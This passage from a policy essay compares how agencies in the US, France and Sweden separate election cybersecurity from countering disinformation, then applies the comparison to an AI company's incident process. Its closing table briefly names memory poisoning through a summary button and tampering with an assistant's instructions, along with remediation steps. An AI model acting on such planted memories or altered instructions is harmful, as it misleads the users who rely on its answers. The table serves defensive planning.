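The provenance record is easily lost because it is usually stored as extra data attached to the file. A screenshot doesn't include this data, and many websites delete it when they compress an upload.

A watermark is harder to lose than a signed record because it's part of the picture or sound. The generator makes small changes that people don't notice, in a pattern that a detector can find later. Google's SynthID works this way. A good watermark can survive cropping and compression, but it holds much less information than a signed record, and a determined person may be able to damage it. Developers can combine the two by having the watermark point to a full record stored elsewhere.

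### A genuine video with a false caption

Suppose a woman films a locked side door at a school on election morning. That door never opens, and voters are using the main entrance around the corner. Her camera signs the video. Somebody else posts the untouched file with the caption "They've locked us out. Don't bother coming."

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the signature valid? | Yes |
| Has the file changed since the camera signed it? | No |
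| Did AI make or edit it? | No |
| Are the recorded time and place right? | Yes |
| Is the caption true? | Not checked |

Voters who see the video may stay at home even though every check was correct. The signature covers the video file but not the caption, which is separate text on a social media page. A "verified" badge could make the post more convincing, since few people will think about what it verifies.

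Provenance would help more if the video were from an earlier election. The poster could still use it, but anyone who opened the provenance record would see the old date. Provenance could also help the woman if the main entrance really had been locked and officials dismissed her video as an AI fake, because she could show that it came from her camera unaltered.

Provenance helps trace honest publishers' work and expose altered copies of it. It can also identify AI content from companies that mark their output. It's much less effective against people who don't want their work traced. Whoever made the fake accuser in Texas had no reason to attach an accurate record, and nearly all other online videos lack one too. The absence of a record or mark is therefore poor evidence of whether something is fake or real.

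The records also depend on system security. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign an image it hadn't taken. The signatures were mathematically valid, but because of the flaw, people could no longer rely on them as evidence of a picture's origin. A stolen signing key would cause the same problem.

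### Whether the marks reach viewers

Provenance information can't help people who never see it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded one AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, and it did so in the description, which most people don't open. In a broader test reported the same month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30 percent of 516 posts of AI-made content.

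Both tests checked for labels, so they don't show how often the underlying records survived. A platform may keep a record without displaying it, or read it and then delete it. The difference matters little to an ordinary viewer, but a fact-checker who downloads the video would benefit if the record were still there.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect, as far as that is technically feasible. Organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes must disclose that AI made or altered them, with lighter rules for art and satire. They must also disclose when AI wrote text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these rules, although the European Commission had proposed more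 time for generators already on the market to add the marks.

These duties apply to the companies that provide generators and to the people who use them professionally. The labelling article doesn't require social media platforms to keep or display the marks, and someone who posts a deepfake purely as a private individual has no duty to disclose it. The locked-door video needs no label because it wasn't made with AI.

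## Should the same bodies pursue both goals?

A government security agency could investigate a hack of the election office's website without judging anyone's opinions. To respond to the post with the video of the locked school door, its staff would have to decide that the caption is false and then act against a citizen's speech. Many people think a security agency should never do that. Others reply that if one agency handles hacking and another handles deception, both will miss attackers who combine the two.

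### The case for separation

Breaking into a computer is a crime nearly everywhere, and investigators can usually find out what the intruder read, changed or blocked. False speech is often lawful. US law makes it a crime to lie about voting to keep people from the polls, but someone who posts the locked-door video believing its caption has probably broken no law.

Security agencies also use methods suited to stopping intruders. They keep evidence secret, act quickly and pass warnings to companies. These methods are fine for dealing with a malicious web address, but more troubling for dealing with a claim about the government, because officials may be mistaken about the claim or may want people to disbelieve it.

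The case of Hunter Biden's laptop shows how a warning about hacking can lead to a judgement about content. Shortly before the 2020 election, the FBI warned social media companies that Russia might leak hacked documents, and some companies then banned hacked material, according to the US Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). A month before the vote, several platforms suppressed a report based on files from the laptop of Joe Biden's son because they believed it came from a Russian hacking operation. In fact, the laptop was genuine, and prosecutors used it as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024. The FBI had good reason to issue a warning, since Russia had leaked hacked documents in 2016, and the companies made the decision themselves. But voters had less chance to read a real story because the companies were wrong about where the files came from.

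An agency that depends on invitations has a further reason to stay out of disputes over speech, because a county clerk who regards CISA as a censor may refuse its network tests. The Trump administration cited CISA's work on false posts when it cut the agency, and election offices also lost network tests. They lost none when the State Department closed its Global Engagement Center, which dealt with foreign propaganda. Keeping the two goals in separate agencies seems to limit the damage when a dispute over speech goes badly. But Trump had also quarrelled with CISA's director over whether the 2020 election was secure, so he might have cut the agency anyway.

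### What *Murthy v. Missouri* decided

In 2022, Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies. They said the officials had pressured platforms to remove lawful posts about COVID-19 and elections. A district judge agreed and in July 2023 ordered the officials to stop urging platforms to remove protected speech.

The federal appeals court narrowed his order. It distinguished coercion, which involves a threat of punishment, from "significant encouragement", which involves active control over a company's decision. It found that the White House, the surgeon general's office and the FBI had probably done both, while CISA had done only the second.

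In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, six to three. It decided only that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they hadn't shown an injury that would let a court hear their request. Because they wanted to prevent future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that an agency would soon cause a platform to restrict at least one of them. The court found that the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had started doing so before the officials contacted them. The one plaintiff who complained of restrictions on his election posts offered no evidence that the FBI or CISA had caused them.

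The court did not decide whether CISA or anyone else had violated the First Amendment. In a footnote, it also declined to say whether the appeals court had used the right test for when government pressure makes a company's decision the government's own. *SCOTUS Finds No Standing for Plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), from the privacy group EPIC, described the decision as "clearing the way" for officials to share information with platforms. That is true in practice, because the order against them no longer stands, but officials still don't know exactly how much pressure the law allows.

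In a dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri* that two other justices joined, Alito (2024) quoted the district court's description of "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" by high-ranking officials. The description fits some defendants better than others. White House officials demanded that Facebook remove posts while publicly raising the possibility of changes to antitrust law. CISA forwarded other people's reports until mid-2022, typically with a note saying that a company's response would not affect how CISA treated it. A company that needs the government's goodwill may not believe such a note, but sending one is still very different from making a threat.

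The parties settled in March 2026. Under the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*, CISA and two health authorities may not threaten social media companies with punishment to make them remove protected speech, or "unilaterally direct or veto" the companies' moderation decisions. The terms last ten years but cover only the plaintiffs' own posts on five platforms. Agencies may still publicly call a post wrong and give companies information to use as they wish. CISA could therefore bring back its Rumor Control page, and could probably forward posts again. The decree doesn't bind the FBI, although the appeals court had found its conduct worse than CISA's.

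The government admitted nothing in the settlement, and by then it was barely opposed to the plaintiffs. President Trump had condemned the earlier contacts as censorship on his first day back in office, and one of the original plaintiffs was running the National Institutes of Health. The decree is therefore poor evidence of what CISA did in 2020. Neither the decree nor the ruling bars one agency from both securing election systems and correcting false claims about them.

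### The case for joining them

Attackers have no reason to keep system breaches separate from disinformation. In 2020, Iranian operatives made a video simulating an election hack, using voter records they had actually stolen. Officials had to know about both the breach and the video to understand the purpose of the theft and to identify which part of the video was real. Only then could they tell voters that the breach was small and the rest was staged.

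The European Commission says that cyberattacks can be coordinated with information manipulation. The EU has set up Hybrid Rapid Response Teams, which can help a member state with both. Investigations into cyberattacks and information manipulation also share technical evidence.

Another argument is that separate bodies leave gaps. *En ny myndighet för psykologiskt försvar* (2018), the Swedish government's order for an inquiry into a new agency, cites a survey of 168 public authorities. Only a little over a third saw themselves as part of Sweden's "psychological defence", its protection against foreign propaganda, though many did work that contributed to it. Authorities that don't see this work as their responsibility are unlikely to notice when nobody is doing it.

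Supporters of separation can answer that two agencies can share evidence without merging. Statskontoret, the Swedish public management agency that had carried out the survey, took roughly this view of part of the later proposal. It agreed that coordination had to improve but opposed a national centre inside the new agency, because the authorities could work together in other ways. It took no position on whether Sweden needed the new agency, saying that essential evidence was missing.

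Separate agencies don't always cooperate on their own, however. Sweden's psychological defence agency opened in 2022, but in 2026 the government still had to instruct it to work more closely with the national cyber centre on spotting links between cyberattacks and influence operations, according to *Nationell strategi för psykologiskt försvar*, the defence ministry's first strategy on the subject. The instruction suggests that the two bodies weren't cooperating enough, and that a government can try to fix this without merging them.

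In a merged body, the larger job may crowd out the smaller one. SGDSN, the French secretariat that oversees both kinds of work, had 696 people at its cybersecurity agency and 56 at its service for countering foreign information manipulation, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2024*. If the two shared a budget and a director, a serious hack could easily take up the smaller group's time.

### How France limits VIGINUM

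In France, ANSSI protects computer systems, and VIGINUM, created in 2021, detects foreign digital interference. Both belong to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which reports to the prime minister. They have separate staff and powers, but a single official can require them to communicate.

That official, Nicolas Roche, explained VIGINUM's limits to members of parliament in March 2026. Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026) records the four conditions that define its remit:

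- A foreign state or other foreign actor is involved.
- The content is plainly inaccurate or misleading.
- Somebody is spreading it artificially, on a large scale and on purpose.
- It could harm the fundamental interests of the nation.

Roche said the last two matter most. He insisted that VIGINUM is not a "ministry of truth". Its staff look mainly at networks of fake accounts and websites, and they use only publicly available information. France's data protection authority and an ethics committee supervise them.

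The conditions would probably cover a case in France like that of the fake accuser in Texas, since bots spread that video and analysts traced it to Russia. They would not cover a chatbot's mistake or a French citizen's false caption. But staff often have to examine an account before they know who runs it. VIGINUM has documented 259 cases of manipulation since 2021 and linked 174 of them to foreign interference, according to *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen !* (Beaune and Loiseau, 2026). Some of the other 85 may well have involved French people.

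VIGINUM's limits have also loosened. It could originally collect data only from platforms with at least five million users, but a decree in February 2026 removed this minimum and let it keep data for longer. Roche said operations often begin on small platforms, which is a good reason for removing the minimum, and the decree strengthened the ethics committee too. But a service created to watch very large public platforms can now collect posts from much smaller communities.

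VIGINUM found at least four foreign operations during the municipal elections of March 2026. Roche said that few people saw them and that the countermeasures had broadly worked. But his figures measure only how many people saw the operations, which might have failed without countermeasures, as many do. He added that only an election judge can decide whether interference distorted a vote. This division of labour is sensible, and Romania's experience shows how hard the judge's decision can be.

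Beaune, a senior government adviser, and Loiseau, a member of the European Parliament, call VIGINUM essential but purely reactive. They want France to copy Canada, where a task force coordinates the intelligence services during elections and an independent panel decides whether to warn the public. They argue that foreign meddling had no significant effect on recent Canadian elections because officials exposed it. Nobody can confirm this without comparing those elections to a similar one in which officials stayed silent. The panel is still a good idea, because it takes the decision to warn the public away from the security services and the politicians who might benefit.

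VIGINUM seems to have avoided CISA's political trouble so far. At the hearing, speakers for the far-right National Rally and the left-wing France Unbowed both praised the secretariat's work, though they disagreed about almost everything else. They may only have been polite, and neither party was in government. But Republicans and Democrats in Congress seem very unlikely to both praise CISA's work on misinformation.

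### Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency

Sweden separates the two jobs further. Its national cyber centre belongs to the signals intelligence agency, while the Psychological Defence Agency handles foreign influence. In *Our mission*, the Psychological Defence Agency limits itself to information that "antagonistic foreign powers" direct at Sweden, and says its purpose is to protect free expression and an open society. It trains public officials, studies open sources and advises organisations under attack.

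Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar) sometimes exposes influence operations itself. Its report *Nätverket Holiday* (2026) describes about 1,200 partly AI-driven accounts on X. The agency believes that a state bought the network from a company in East Asia and used it against Sweden and several other countries.

The Swedish agency also has a task that VIGINUM's four conditions don't include. The 2026 strategy calls strengthening *försvarsvilja*, the population's will to defend the country, a core task of psychological defence. This will is a particular attitude, whereas information integrity protects the way people reach their views. A Swede who reads all the evidence and concludes that surrender would save more lives than resistance may have reasoned soundly, but she counts as a failure for this part of the agency's work. A country that fears a Russian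 attack has obvious reasons to want its citizens to resist, but the agency will find it harder to stay neutral about honest arguments for surrender than a body with no such task.

Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar rated its own 2025 results as "good" in its *Årsredovisning 2025* (2026). The agency had 86 employees at the end of the year, reached about 18,000 people through training and similar work, and sent the government 37 written reports. Under its grading rules, results that match the previous year's can count as good. None of these figures measures whether Swedes became harder to deceive. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, has separately evaluated the structure of the agency's courses, but a well-designed course may not change what people believe.

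| | CISA in 2020 | VIGINUM | Psychological Defence Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who secures systems?** | The same agency | ANSSI, under the same secretariat | A cyber centre in another agency |
| **Whose messages does it cover?** | Anyone's, if they concern voting | Foreign actors' | Hostile foreign powers' |
| **What does it do about them?** | Publishes corrections and forwards reports to platforms | Detects and exposes networks | Analyses, trains, advises and exposes |
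| **Does it cover unintended errors?** | Yes, through corrections | No | Not as its main job |

Restricting an agency to foreign actors answers much of the free-speech objection, but it leaves out many of the false beliefs that voters get from domestic sources. CISA's corrections could address those beliefs.

### The dispute over "information security"

NIST uses "information security" to mean system security. Russia and China use the phrase more broadly, to include protection from content that a government considers dangerous. In 2011 they joined Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in sending the United Nations a draft code of conduct for information security. States that adopted the code would pledge to help curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability. They would also pledge to respect people's freedom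 to seek and share information, but only within the limits of national law.

Under such a code, a hacker who shuts down a power station and a blogger who reports that officials stuffed ballot boxes could both count as threats to information security. The blogger may be right, and an accurate report of fraud is probably more destabilising than a false one. A government that wanted to arrest her could present the arrest as cooperation against a shared threat.

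The United States and its allies have generally opposed this usage and preferred "cybersecurity". The main Western-backed treaty on computer crime is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which Russia has never joined. It starts with offences against the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer data and systems. It also covers some content, such as sexual images of children, but does not criminalise destabilising a government with words.

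Western practice doesn't fully match that position. The EU has sanctioned pro-Kremlin media outlets, which the European Commission calls a direct threat to the EU's "public order and security". Russian officials can point out that this resembles their own idea of information security. The sanctions target outlets that run a foreign state's campaigns, and don't stop Europeans from holding or expressing the same opinions. But they also keep willing readers from material that is sometimes true, so they restrict information and need a better justification than being labeled a security measure.

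Governments can reduce this danger by naming the conduct they object to. A rule against "harmful information" gives officials plenty of excuses to arrest a blogger who writes under her own name, while a rule against hidden sponsors and networks of fake accounts gives them few. Similarly, calling false beliefs a "security" problem does harm even in a democracy, because it encourages people to accept secrecy and speed in decisions that usually need open argument.

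### One team, one threshold, one incident process?

An AI company faces a smaller version of the same choice. The First Amendment doesn't restrict private companies, so the company can ban political campaigning. But a company whose assistant answers hundreds of millions of people can do a lot of damage by judging political claims badly.

A single team makes sense for investigating misuse, and Anthropic's threat intelligence team already investigates both hackers and propagandists. It makes less sense for the model's own mistakes, which misuse monitoring doesn't catch. Somebody else has to be responsible for the accuracy of answers, preferably with a separate budget, so that the work doesn't stop whenever there is a serious breach.

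The misuse team also needs a rule for political speech. VIGINUM's condition that the actor be foreign is of little use to a company with customers in nearly every country, but its condition about artificial spread is much more useful. A domestic campaign that runs 500 fake accounts deceives people as much as a foreign one does, and the company can ban it without deciding whether the tax policy it promotes is sound. When a government reports an account, the company should log the request and decide under its own published rules. The Supreme Court looked for this kind of independent judgement in *Murthy*, and a log would let outsiders check for it.

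A company should keep separate thresholds for hacking and manipulation. If it averaged the two scores, a model that scored 9 out of 10 for hacking and 1 for manipulation would get a 5, the same as a model that scored 5 on both, although the first is much more dangerous. The tests also differ too much to combine. But some skills, such as phishing, matter for both goals, so the company can test them once and count the result under each threshold.

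One process with two owners would probably work best for incidents. Whoever receives a report would ask whether anybody read, changed or blocked something without permission, and whether users may have come to believe something the evidence doesn't support. Each "yes" would go to a different team, and the case would stay open until both had finished.

| Incident | Security team | Team responsible for answers |
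|---|---|---|
| A company's summary button plants a memory | Deletes the memory and blocks the link | Finds the answers it affected and tells the user |
| An intruder rewrites the assistant's instructions | Shuts out the intruder and restores the instructions | Tells users who got altered answers |
| A thief copies a customer database | Investigates and warns the customers | Nothing, unless the thief uses the data to deceive people |
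| The chatbot gives a wrong registration deadline | Nothing | Corrects the answer and tells users who asked |

Telling users about an error is more feasible here than in most cases of false belief. A newspaper doesn't know who read a mistaken article, but a chatbot company may have a record of everyone who asked about a Michigan deadline. Searching those conversations intrudes on people's privacy, so the company should keep the search narrow and tell users in advance that it may search. Many users would probably accept this for an error that could keep someone from voting.

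A joint process can also delay responses. The security team should be able to shut out an intruder before anyone estimates how many people he misled, and the information integrity team should be able to correct a false deadline without proof of a break-in.
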